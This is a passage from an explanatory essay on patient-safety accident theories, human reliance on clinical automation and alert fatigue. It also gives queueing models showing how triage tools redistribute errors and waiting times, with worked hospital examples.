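Larouzee and Le Coze accept that people read the diagram differently but regard this flexibility as part of its success, because it gives managers, engineers and clinicians something to discuss together. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but the ambiguity can do more damage in an investigation. If one reviewer sees the nurse's dismissal as a hole in the defences and another sees it as the arrow passing through them, they may disagree about what to fix even though they agree on the diagram.

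### A theory that nobody can refute

Reason conceded that his model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". After any accident, an investigator can call whatever went wrong a hole and say that the holes lined up, so no accident could count against the model. He replied that he never meant it as that kind of scientific theory and that practical usefulness mattered more.

Some of his specific claims are easier to test. For example, he hypothesized that systems with more latent conditions have more accidents, and a study of hospitals could find no such relationship.

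Without a decisive experiment, the dispute has also depended on reputations and money. Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some critics had commercial reasons to promote alternatives, and note that Reason himself worked part-time for a consultancy until 2012. This does not show who is right, but it may help explain why each side has accused the other of attacking positions nobody holds.

### How far back to look

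In 1997, Reason worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote transport-safety specialists who warned in 2004 that investigations could become witch-hunts for "latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error.

Hopkins's partial answer is that investigators should concentrate on causes somebody can control, because every accident has endless necessary causes (the woman with weak kidneys would not have been harmed at this hospital if she had gone to another). This rules out the absurd causes but may still leave dozens. A hospital can control its weekend budget, its choice of software and its recruitment of pharmacists, and an investigator could study any of these for months.

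In health care, the more common fault seems to be ending the investigation too early. Wong and Pawlicki cite reviews which found that investigators using root cause analysis, the usual method for hospital incidents, often stop at a human error without looking for its causes.

### Rival theories

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to substitute something else. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions. Researchers who studied nuclear aircraft carriers objected that the carriers have both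 properties but few accidents. In the gentamicin case the coupling was fairly loose, since staff had from Friday to Sunday to notice the error. A pump that changed the dose automatically after each blood test would leave them less time.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in gradual change. In 1997 he described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable or the work becomes unsafe. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people away from the first two and towards the third. Each shortcut makes sense to the person who takes it, but together they wear away the safeguards. Extra barriers can hide this drift because, as Wong and Pawlicki explain, people rarely notice that the main barrier has failed when a backup stops the accident. The weekday pharmacist and the outdated dose table are an example.

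Leveson's own theory is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or software, needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. Managers and regulators are controllers too. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no component has broken.

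Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the theory to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everybody believed could not react with the catalyst. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had retested it. Gas built up, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, thought the process was going too slowly, and added heat. The protective equipment worked as designed until the reactor burst.

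The outdated dose table is a similar case, and STAMP directs attention to whoever should have known that the limits had changed.

There is little evidence so far that methods based on STAMP find more hazards than older ones. Leveson considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the best in the process industry. An expert team there had used HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from intended operation, and produced 436 actions, but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Both HAZOP and Leveson's STAMP-based method gave useful results, and she reports that the main difference was the gaps in the HAZOP results. But the comparison covered only one plant, and Leveson developed the newer method.

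Hollnagel begins with work that goes well. He calls the usual approach, which aims for as few failures as possible, Safety-I, and proposes Safety-II, which aims for as many successes as possible. In his view, success and failure both come from the approximate adjustments people make because time, staff and information never quite match the plan. These adjustments usually work, but sometimes, in what he calls functional resonance, several reinforce one another and produce a bad outcome that none would have caused alone.

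Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) draws each activity as a hexagon whose corners are its input, preconditions, resources, timing, control and output. For "review the kidney warning", the input is the warning, the precondition is a recent blood test, the resource is a nurse, the time is whatever the nurse can spare from the drug round, the control is hospital policy and the output is a decision. The analyst links the hexagons and looks for places where ordinary variation in one activity could disrupt another. For example, late blood results could make the warnings arrive in the middle of the drug round.

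Leveson rejects most of this. She argues that FRAM describes a system without providing a way to analyse it, that engineers have never practised the purely reactive Safety-I that Hollnagel criticises, and that different results must have different explanations. For example, brakes stop a car because they perform as designed, not because their performance varies. The example is less convincing when applied to people. The nurse's habit of closing warnings quickly probably helped other patients get their drugs on time, but on Sunday it harmed one. Leveson is still right that an investigator must explain why the habit caused harm that time.

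Two frameworks from health care are closer to checklists than to theories of cause. SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), which Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in 2006, describes a work system of people, tasks, tools, physical surroundings and organisation. These shape the process of care, which affects outcomes for patients and staff. In 2010, Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh proposed a model specifically for health information technology. Its eight dimensions are hardware and software, clinical content, the user interface, people, workflow and communication, internal policies and culture, external rules and pressures, and measurement and monitoring. Separating software from clinical content is especially useful. The program that checked the gentamicin order had no bug for a technical test to find, but a review of its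 clinical content would have found the old table.

### One alert, seven investigations

Suppose seven investigators, each using a different approach, examine the kidney warning that the nurse closed on Sunday.

| Approach | Main question |
|---|---|
| Reason | Which defences failed, and which weaknesses were there beforehand? |
| Perrow | Did the warning interact with other systems in unplanned ways, and how much time did staff have to recover? |
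| Rasmussen | What pressures made it normal to close warnings unread, and over how many months? |
| STAMP | Who can change the threshold, and what do they know about false warnings? |
| FRAM and Safety-II | How do nurses handle these warnings on weekends when nobody is harmed? |
| SEIPS | How did staffing, tasks, screen, ward and policy combine to make dismissal likely? |
| Sittig and Singh | Which of the eight dimensions had problems, and was anyone counting dismissals? |

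None of the seven investigators would accept "the nurse was careless" as an explanation, but they would need different evidence. An investigator following Reason could begin with the patient's record and the hospital's policies. One following Rasmussen would need months of alert logs, and one following Hollnagel would have to observe the ward on some weekends when nothing went wrong. An investigator using STAMP might hardly visit the ward if the software company controls the warning threshold and has never received figures on false warnings.

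They would also disagree about remedies. Suppose the hospital proposes to send a second copy of each warning to the doctor on call. In the Swiss cheese model, this adds another slice, which might well catch the next case. Perrow's follower would object that the nurse may now leave the warning to the doctor while the doctor leaves it to the nurse. Rasmussen's follower would add that whenever the doctor catches a case, nobody will notice that the nurses have stopped reading the warnings. The investigator using STAMP would raise the threshold first, because both copies rely on the same low threshold and the doctor will soon be closing them too. The hospital could test this disagreement by adding the second warning on some wards, raising the threshold on others, and comparing how many cases of kidney damage staff miss.

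## Theories of how automation changes the work of its users

Nurses in such a trial would soon learn that a doctor also receives the warning, and some would work differently as a result. Psychologists first studied adjustments like this in process plants and aircraft. They proposed theories to explain why people stop checking some automatic systems and start ignoring others.

### Bainbridge's ironies

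In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, where a computer ran the plant under normal conditions and an operator took over when something went wrong. Her argument has five main premises.

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
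2. Most of the rest consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a highly motivated person loses effective visual attention after about half an hour if very little happens on the display.
4. Taking over requires practised skills, knowledge in frequent use and a current picture of the process. An operator who only watches has little chance to keep up any of them.
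5. Operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than average and less other work.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone who has been controlling the process all along can do. She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

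The premise that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people applies fairly well to decision support. Programmers can specify a dose limit, so software checks doses and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Tools that learn from past cases do best on patients who resemble many earlier ones, which leaves the unusual patients to clinicians.

The premise that people mostly monitor the automation applies much less in a hospital, where a doctor still signs every prescription and a radiologist still reads every scan, whether or not the software flags anything. The kidney warning in the gentamicin case is closer to the plant Bainbridge described, because the nurse may not look at the blood tests at all unless the software flags them.

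Rare errors are a problem in both settings. A nurse who rechecked the 730 patients whom the hypothetical triage tool ranked as not urgent would find one error in every 73 patients. The nurse has to do something for each patient, so is less likely to lose attention than someone watching a dial, but would still rarely find an error.

Clinicians probably lose skill in parts of their job more than in the whole. A doctor who always accepts the default dose still practises medicine but no longer works out doses. A clinician's understanding of the patient's current state also depends on the tool. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. A doctor who has read only a language model's summary of the notes may lack the similar feel that comes from having just examined the patient.

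In a crisis, clinicians usually have minutes rather than seconds to overrule a tool, but its errors often involve patients who are hard to assess.

Bainbridge considered another irony more serious than the limits of attention. The computer was installed because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is working properly. If people's judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to review the computer's. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. This is too pessimistic for a triage nurse, who can see that a patient is grey and sweating when the software has only the recorded answers. The objection is stronger when a radiologist checks software that is more accurate on average and has used the same image. If they disagree, the radiologist has no obvious way to tell which is wrong.

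Bainbridge also wrote briefly about computers that only give advice. People following advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. But she also cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A clinician who assesses each patient before looking at the software's answer will keep the skill, but may save no time.

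*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Specialists often use these to make people behave more uniformly, even though they work only because people adapt what they do to the situation.

### Four stages of automation

A tool replaces more or less of a clinician's thinking depending on which part of the work it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In each class, the machine can do anything from a little of the work to all of it.

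| | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alert | Software reads the order and the record | Software applies its rules | Prescriber, sometimes with a suggested alternative | Prescriber |
| Triage score | Staff enter answers and measurements | Software calculates the score | Software suggests a level, nurse confirms or changes it | Nurse |
| Automatic referral | Software reads the record | Software estimates the risk | Software | Software, perhaps with time for someone to cancel |

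If the triage software showed only a number, it would stop at analysis, and the nurse would still have to decide what the number meant for this patient. When the software turns the number into "level 4", it proposes a decision for the nurse to accept. If it makes referrals automatically, a wrong decision affects the patient unless somebody steps in.

A NASA presentation summarises the usual prediction that a higher degree of automation helps more when it is right and causes greater problems when it fails. One reason is that people lose track of a situation they no longer have to analyse. The stages are only a rough guide, though. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, accept that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in real control rooms. In a hospital, the effect of the same suggested level could differ considerably depending on whether a nurse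 has two patients waiting or twenty, or whether the ward requires a written reason for every override.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which they attributed largely to false alarms. Abuse is automating a function, or installing the automation, without proper regard for its effects on the people who must work with it.

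Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. In the example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the controllers' benefit.

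Misuse corresponds roughly to over-reliance and disuse to under-reliance. Designers and managers commit abuse, which can cause both misuse and disuse, even though those two terms seem to blame the user. In Reason's terms, abuse is a latent condition. For example, a hospital that installs a triage tool and removes a nurse from the desk because of it makes over-reliance likely before anyone has seen a patient.

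### Complacency and bias

Researchers separately developed two ideas about over-reliance on automation. In automation bias, users substitute the system's advice for their own assessment. In automation complacency, they monitor the system less than its reliability warrants, typically while busy with other tasks.

Suppose software monitors the observations of 30 patients on a ward and flags those who are getting worse. A nurse on the drug round does not look at the unflagged patients for three hours, and one of them deteriorates. The nurse's failure to check may be complacency. It would be automation bias if the nurse had gone to the patient's bed, seen "low risk" on the screen and cut the examination short. Both are errors of omission, and a record of the patient's outcome would not distinguish them.

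Complacency is also hard to prove from a single failure. Nobody can check everything, so a nurse who divided the three hours sensibly would still miss some patients. To call the nurse complacent, one needs to know how often the software fails, how serious the failures are and what other work the nurse had to do.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one and the person shifts attention to the tasks that seem to need it more. With automation bias, the advice guides attention, so the person looks for less evidence or gives less weight to contrary evidence. Each case that turns out well encourages the person to attend a little less next time, until a failure interrupts the process.

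Some people who follow wrong advice from a tool have already looked at the information that contradicts it. They may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the tool anyway, or looked without taking the information in. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, and operators wrote down numbers without noticing what they were. A hospital that wants to prove its staff are checking has the same difficulty, because a computer log can show that a doctor opened the blood results but not that the doctor thought about them.

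### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust usually encourages reliance, which is a behaviour, but other factors also affect it. A nurse may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it because overruling it requires filling in a form. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing how people use the tool.

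Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it tends to produce misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, and it tends to produce disuse. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, and specificity is the degree to which trust applies to particular functions rather than the whole system.

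A nurse's trust in a tool can be well calibrated on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a triage tool recognises 95% of emergencies in younger adults and 65% in elderly patients, and sees equal numbers of emergencies in both groups. A nurse who expects it to recognise 80% is right overall, but will double-check too many younger patients and too few elderly ones. Telling staff that the tool is "80% sensitive" would not correct this, but telling them that it misses more emergencies in elderly patients might.

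People rely on automated aids both too much and too little. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite evidence that some people keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) found that students searching blurred images for a target did worse with an aid than they would have done by following it every time.

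Clinicians also get lopsided evidence about how much to trust an automated system. A false alarm usually becomes obvious within minutes, when the patient turns out to be fine, but a nurse may never hear about a miss if the patient goes home and later attends another hospital.

### Acting on warnings and relaxing in silence

A warning system gives its user information both when it warns and when it stays silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, therefore distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is not taking precautions when it is silent. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "over-reliance" also covers obeying a false warning.

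Compliance with a warning should depend on the chance that the warning is true, known as the positive predictive value. Reliance on silence should depend on the chance that an unflagged patient is well, known as the negative predictive value. False alarms mostly lower the positive predictive value, and misses mostly lower the negative predictive value. The hypothetical triage tool, with 100 urgent patients among 1,000, illustrates the size of these effects.

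| | Original tool | Twice the false alarms | Twice the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is urgent | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is urgent | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

If a warning system gave more false alarms, a perfectly rational nurse would act on fewer warnings but would still check unflagged patients almost as rarely as before. If the system missed more patients who needed attention, the nurse would check more unflagged patients but would respond to warnings much as before.

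Real users do not always match their behaviour to the kind of error an aid makes. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones but never missed a failure. These students knew which kind of error to expect, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they kept checking it and steered worse than students with a perfect aid. Another group, whose aid missed 32 of 40 failures, acted on all the warnings it did give.

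Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of error. The aid showed red when it detected a target and green when it did not. Green was right 90% of the time in two groups, but students relied on it only in the group where red was right 95% of the time. Where red was right 75% of the time, they gave green no measurable weight. Changing the accuracy of green did not affect how they responded to red.

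People may notice false alarms more than misses, but that can be at most part of the explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every image whether they had been right. People may also be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so that any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to relax. In a hospital this could protect some patients, because a nurse who no longer trusts a tool after its false alarms might examine unflagged patients more carefully and find some of those it missed. The extra checks would take time from other work.

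Wickens and Colcombe viewed false alarms more favourably. Student pilots did a steering task while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. When the experimenters lowered the alert's threshold, so that it gave four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less but steered better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses do enough harm to justify some extra false alarms. However, about half the aircraft in their task were on a conflicting course, so 42 of the 58 warnings from the basic version of this alert were true. Few hospital alerts are designed to detect such common events.

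### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or not at all, to warnings after receiving many useless ones. It usually begins when designers make the reasonable choice to set the alert threshold low because they worry more about misses than false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often do this without considering how rare the condition is, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars.

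Acting on a warning makes sense only if the warning is likely enough to be true. Let *p* be the chance that it is true, *M* the harm from ignoring a true warning, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If ignoring a true warning is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, *p* must be more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

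The hypothetical triage tool is well above this limit when 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent. When only 10 are urgent, 9 of its 207 flags are correct, or about 4%, so a nurse with no other information would do best to ignore them all. The 9 urgent patients then do not benefit from the tool's correct warnings. This is under-reliance, even though the nurse has judged the tool's accuracy correctly.

The nurse could instead quickly check each flagged patient, which is less work than acting on the flag and so is worthwhile at a much lower *p*. But at two minutes each, 207 checks would take nearly seven hours. The number of alerts is therefore a problem as well as the proportion that are false, because with so many alerts the nurse doesn't have time to tell the true ones from the false. After enough repetitions, the nurse may close alerts by habit before reading them, and so have no chance to notice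 a true one.

An alert can also be correct but useless. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, distinguishes unjustified alarms from nuisances, which are correct by the system's own settings but continue after the controller has dealt with the problem. A clinical equivalent is a drug interaction warning shown to a doctor who chose the combination deliberately and has already ordered blood tests to monitor it. A software company could count that alert as a success, but it interrupts the doctor without changing anything, and the doctor learns to discount such warnings, just as after a false alarm. Where trust has low specificity, the doctor may also come to discount allergy warnings that are nearly always worth reading.

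### Predictions that evidence can test

If people adjust their attention to their experience of a tool, they should catch a smaller share of its errors when it has been reliable. This would not make a reliable tool worse overall. In the earlier example of dependent checks, clinicians caught 40% of the 100 emergencies that the tool missed, which left 60 unrecognised. If a better tool misses 50 and its more trusting users catch only 10%, 45 go unrecognised. A study that reported only the share of errors caught would make the better tool look more dangerous.

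Higher workload should increase over-reliance on automation, particularly when other tasks compete for attention. The opposite result would be harder to explain, but it has some precedent. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but "much more often stepped in" when loads were heavy. Busy people may use whichever method they trust more, which might be their own.

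People are also likely to follow wrong advice more often when it is harder to check, for example when the relevant blood test is three screens away or the advice is a page of prose. Bainbridge thought that an operator could review a computer's decisions in detail only if the operator could follow the computer's methods and keep up with its speed. But putting the blood test next to the advice will prevent only some of the errors if some people look at the right information without taking it in.

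The theories predict that false alarms will make people slower to respond to true warnings, and that a system's failures to warn will make people check more only if they find out about the failures.

The prediction about skill takes longest to test. Clinicians who use a tool for years should get worse at the task it performs, which would show when the tool is unavailable or wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. A short trial with experienced doctors could therefore find no loss of skill, while doctors who trained with the tool might never have learned to do the task without it.

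## A mathematical account of how triage tools move errors and delays

A triage tool could move harm from some patients to others even if clinicians never lost skill or attention. Simple models can show this by assuming that staff follow every ranking exactly, so any shift in harm comes from the rankings themselves.

### Moving the threshold

Many triage tools calculate a score for each patient and flag those who score above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department, 50 of them have emergencies, and staff act on every flag. The hospital can set the tool to either of two thresholds.

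| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 2 |
| Patients over-triaged | 190 | 380 |
| Patients flagged | 235 | 428 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19% | 11% |

The lower threshold finds three more emergencies and over-triages 190 more patients, or about 63 for each extra emergency. It reduces total harm only if missing an emergency is more than about 63 times as harmful as over-triaging a patient. That could easily be true in a quiet department, where staff have time to see the extra patients early and hardly anyone else waits longer.

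Over-triage does more harm in a full department. Suppose every flagged patient gets an immediate ten-minute assessment that other patients do not. The extra 190 assessments take nearly 32 hours of staff time away from other patients, including the 572 unflagged patients, two of whom are emergencies that the tool still misses. The 48 flagged emergencies may also wait longer, because they now share the urgent queue with 380 false alarms instead of 190. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, also notes that over-triage can add to crowding and misallocate resources. A threshold that suits a quiet department may therefore be too low when the department is full.

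No change of threshold can reduce both kinds of error. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the tool still flags everyone it flagged before, plus some more patients, so misses cannot rise and over-triage cannot fall. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and changing the threshold only moves the tool along the same curve.

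To reduce both errors, the hospital needs a tool with a better curve. A tool with 96% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 2 emergencies and over-triage 190 patients. Such a tool would need more information, such as a blood test, or would have to make better use of what it has. (Separate thresholds for younger and older patients might also help, but that is really a different tool, because it uses age in a new way.)

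A buyer who looks at only one error rate can mistake a lower threshold for a better tool. In *AcuityBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage rate of the models but a relatively high over-triage rate, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate but missed more urgent cases. Those results alone do not show which model better distinguishes urgent cases from the rest.

### Moving patients in the queue

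In radiology, a triage tool can move delay around even if the radiologist eventually reads every scan correctly. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled this at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients with the condition that the tool is meant to detect fall into two groups, those it flags and those it misses, so their average wait depends on the sensitivity, *Se*:

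mean wait of diseased patients = *Se* × mean wait of flagged images + (1 − *Se*) × mean wait of unflagged images

The two waits on the right depend on how busy the radiologist is. The following example uses these assumptions:

- One radiologist reads everything, and an image takes ten minutes on average whether or not the patient has the condition.
- Images arrive at random, 4.8 an hour on average, which keeps the radiologist busy 80% of the time. This is a load of 0.8.
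- Reading times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time already spent on an image gives no clue to how much longer it will take.
- Without the tool, the radiologist reads images in order of arrival. With it, the radiologist reads flagged images first and interrupts an unflagged one whenever a flagged one arrives.
- One patient in ten has the condition. The tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages that Thompson and colleagues found for 82 devices cleared by the FDA.

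At a load of *ρ*, an average of *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) images are ahead of a new one, including the one on the screen. Without the tool, *ρ* is 0.8, so the average is 0.8 / 0.2, or four images. At ten minutes each, the average wait is 40 minutes.

Out of 1,000 images, the tool flags 95 of the 100 with the condition and 99 of the 900 without it, or 19.4% of all images. A flagged image waits only for other flagged images, which make up a load of 0.8 × 0.194, or about 0.155. On average, a flagged image has 0.155 / 0.845 = 0.18 images ahead of it, so its average wait is 1.8 minutes.

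When an unflagged image arrives, the radiologist has 40 minutes of work to do before reading it, and the reading takes ten minutes. While the image is in the system, new flagged images take up 15.5% of the radiologist's time. The image's total time in the system, *T*, therefore satisfies *T* = 50 + 0.155*T*, which gives 59.2 minutes. Subtracting the ten minutes of reading leaves a wait of 49.2 minutes. The general formulas in Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of lecture notes on priority queues, give the same results.

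| Patients, per 1,000 | Number | Wait before | Wait after | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition, flagged | 95 | 40 min | 1.8 min | −60.4 hours |
| With the condition, missed | 5 | 40 min | 49.2 min | +0.8 hours |
| Without it, flagged | 99 | 40 min | 1.8 min | −63.0 hours |
| Without it, unflagged | 801 | 40 min | 49.2 min | +122.6 hours |

Patients with the condition now wait 4.2 minutes on average, about 36 minutes less than before. In the text of their paper, the FDA researchers report a saving of "about an hour" at this load, which cannot be right because the original wait was only about 40 minutes. In a caption, they give roughly 36 minutes, which agrees with the calculation.

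Although the tool saves time on average, the five patients it misses each wait nine minutes longer than before. Slightly more than half of the time saved goes to patients who do not have the condition.

The model assumes that the radiologist interrupts the current image to open a flagged one, which favours the tool. If the radiologist finishes the current image first, flagged images wait 9.5 minutes and unflagged ones 47.3 minutes, so patients with the condition save about 29 minutes on average. Comparing the tool with reading in order of arrival is also a simplification. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* reports that many institutions still read images in that order, but elsewhere radiologists already prioritise cases that the referring doctor has called urgent, so a tool adds less there.

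### Why the average wait does not change

The hours saved and lost in the table add up to zero, so the average wait for all 1,000 patients is still 40 minutes. *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a short explanation. Suppose two ten-minute scans are next to each other in the queue. If the radiologist swaps them, one patient waits ten minutes less and the other ten minutes more. Any new order can be reached through such swaps, so the total stays the same.

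If the scans differ in length, a swap can change the average wait. When a 20-minute scan moves ahead of a 5-minute one, its patient waits 5 minutes less and the other patient waits 20 minutes more. The sum of the waits, each multiplied by its scan's reading time, stays constant, since 20 × 5 equals 5 × 20. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved this for queues with several priority groups. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, explains that taking the quickest cases first therefore minimises the average wait. Thompson and colleagues suggest that scans showing disease may take longer to read, because the radiologist has to document the findings and call other doctors. If so, a tool that moves those scans forward would slightly lengthen the average wait.

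Dijkstra's proof also assumes that the radiologist never sits idle while scans are waiting, that readings are not interrupted, and that the order does not affect arrivals or reading times. The result still holds with the interruptions in the example, but only because reading times are exponential, so a half-read scan takes as long to finish, on average, as a new one. With several radiologists, the rule is no longer exact when scans differ in reading time.

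The least safe assumption in practice is that the tool does not change reading times. If the radiologist spends one extra minute on every scan to check the tool's output, the load rises from 0.8 to 0.88 and the average wait doubles to 81 minutes. If the tool saves a minute per scan, the average wait falls to 23 minutes. A hospital that measures only how fast staff open flagged scans would miss both effects. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) study more generally when it is worth spending time to find out who is urgent and when it is better to serve people in order of arrival.

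### Who waits longer

Thompson and colleagues conclude that a triage tool is most effective in a busy, short-staffed clinic. By the same formulas, the patients it misses also face the longest added delays there. At a load of 0.3, the wait without the tool is only about four minutes, so the tool can make little difference. At a load of 0.95, the average wait is over three hours, and a missed patient waits about 45 minutes longer with the tool than without it.

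The threshold affects delays as well as errors. Suppose the hospital lowers it until sensitivity is 99% and specificity is 50%. The tool now misses one patient in 1,000 instead of five. But at a load of 0.8, so many false alarms join the urgent queue that flagged images wait 7.8 minutes instead of 1.8, and the average time saved for patients with the condition falls from 36 to 31 minutes. The one patient still missed waits 79 minutes. A tool that flags every image saves no time, because the images are again read in order of arrival.

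The tool also delays patients with other emergencies, who are not counted in its miss rate. Suppose 20 of the 900 patients without the target condition have such an emergency. The tool will flag about two of them by accident, and the other 18 will wait nine minutes longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the FDA model to such cases in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In one simulation, one tool detected blocked large arteries in the brain and another detected subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering. Neither was meant to detect subarachnoid haemorrhage, another urgent kind of bleed. Patients with the two target conditions waited less, and those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer.

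Making the subdural tool less specific helped patients with subarachnoid bleeds. The tool examined the same type of scan, so it began to flag many of these bleeds by mistake, and the patients' scans were read sooner than they would have been without the tool, rather than later. The researchers have not been able to confirm their results in a real clinic, partly because it is hard to collect the times and diagnoses for every scan on a reading list.

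A hospital can shift delay between flagged and unflagged images, but shortening one group's average wait lengthens the other's. According to *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018), the possible average waits of two priority groups lie on a straight line. In the worked example, there are about four unflagged images for every flagged one, so taking one minute off the average unflagged wait adds about four minutes to the average flagged wait.

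The best queue order depends on how much harm each minute of waiting does. The Technion notes prove that the total cost of waiting is lowest when groups are ranked by cost per minute of delay divided by average service time. This assumes that each minute of a patient's wait is equally harmful. If the harm accelerates as the wait grows, the few patients with very long waits matter more. In simulations of this case, *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* found that always taking the person most likely to be urgent performed poorly, while a policy with two priority groups did well.

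Two other methods deal with uncertain rankings. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends a middle group for people whom nobody can classify with confidence. Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022), in *Scheduling with Predictions*, let the radiologist stop partway through reading a flagged scan that turns out not to be urgent and open another, which might be one of the emergencies that the tool missed. This would help most where a brief look is enough to judge urgency. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* still lists as an open question how to handle patients whom a tool misses and pushes down the queue.

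### Missing different patients

Two triage methods can have the same miss rate but miss different patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have emergencies, and 100 of them have the same unusual presentation, such as a heart attack with nausea but no chest pain. Each method misses 100 emergencies. The first method's errors are scattered, so it misses 10% of both typical and unusual cases. The second method's errors are systematic, so it misses all 100 unusual cases and none of the typical ones.

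Suppose also that a doctor later sees everyone whom triage missed, and recognises 80% of typical emergencies but only 30% of unusual ones.

| | Scattered errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical emergencies missed at triage | 90 | 0 |
| Unusual emergencies missed at triage | 10 | 100 |
| Typical emergencies the doctor also misses | 18 | 0 |
| Unusual emergencies the doctor also misses | 7 | 70 |
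| Emergencies nobody recognises | 25 | 70 |

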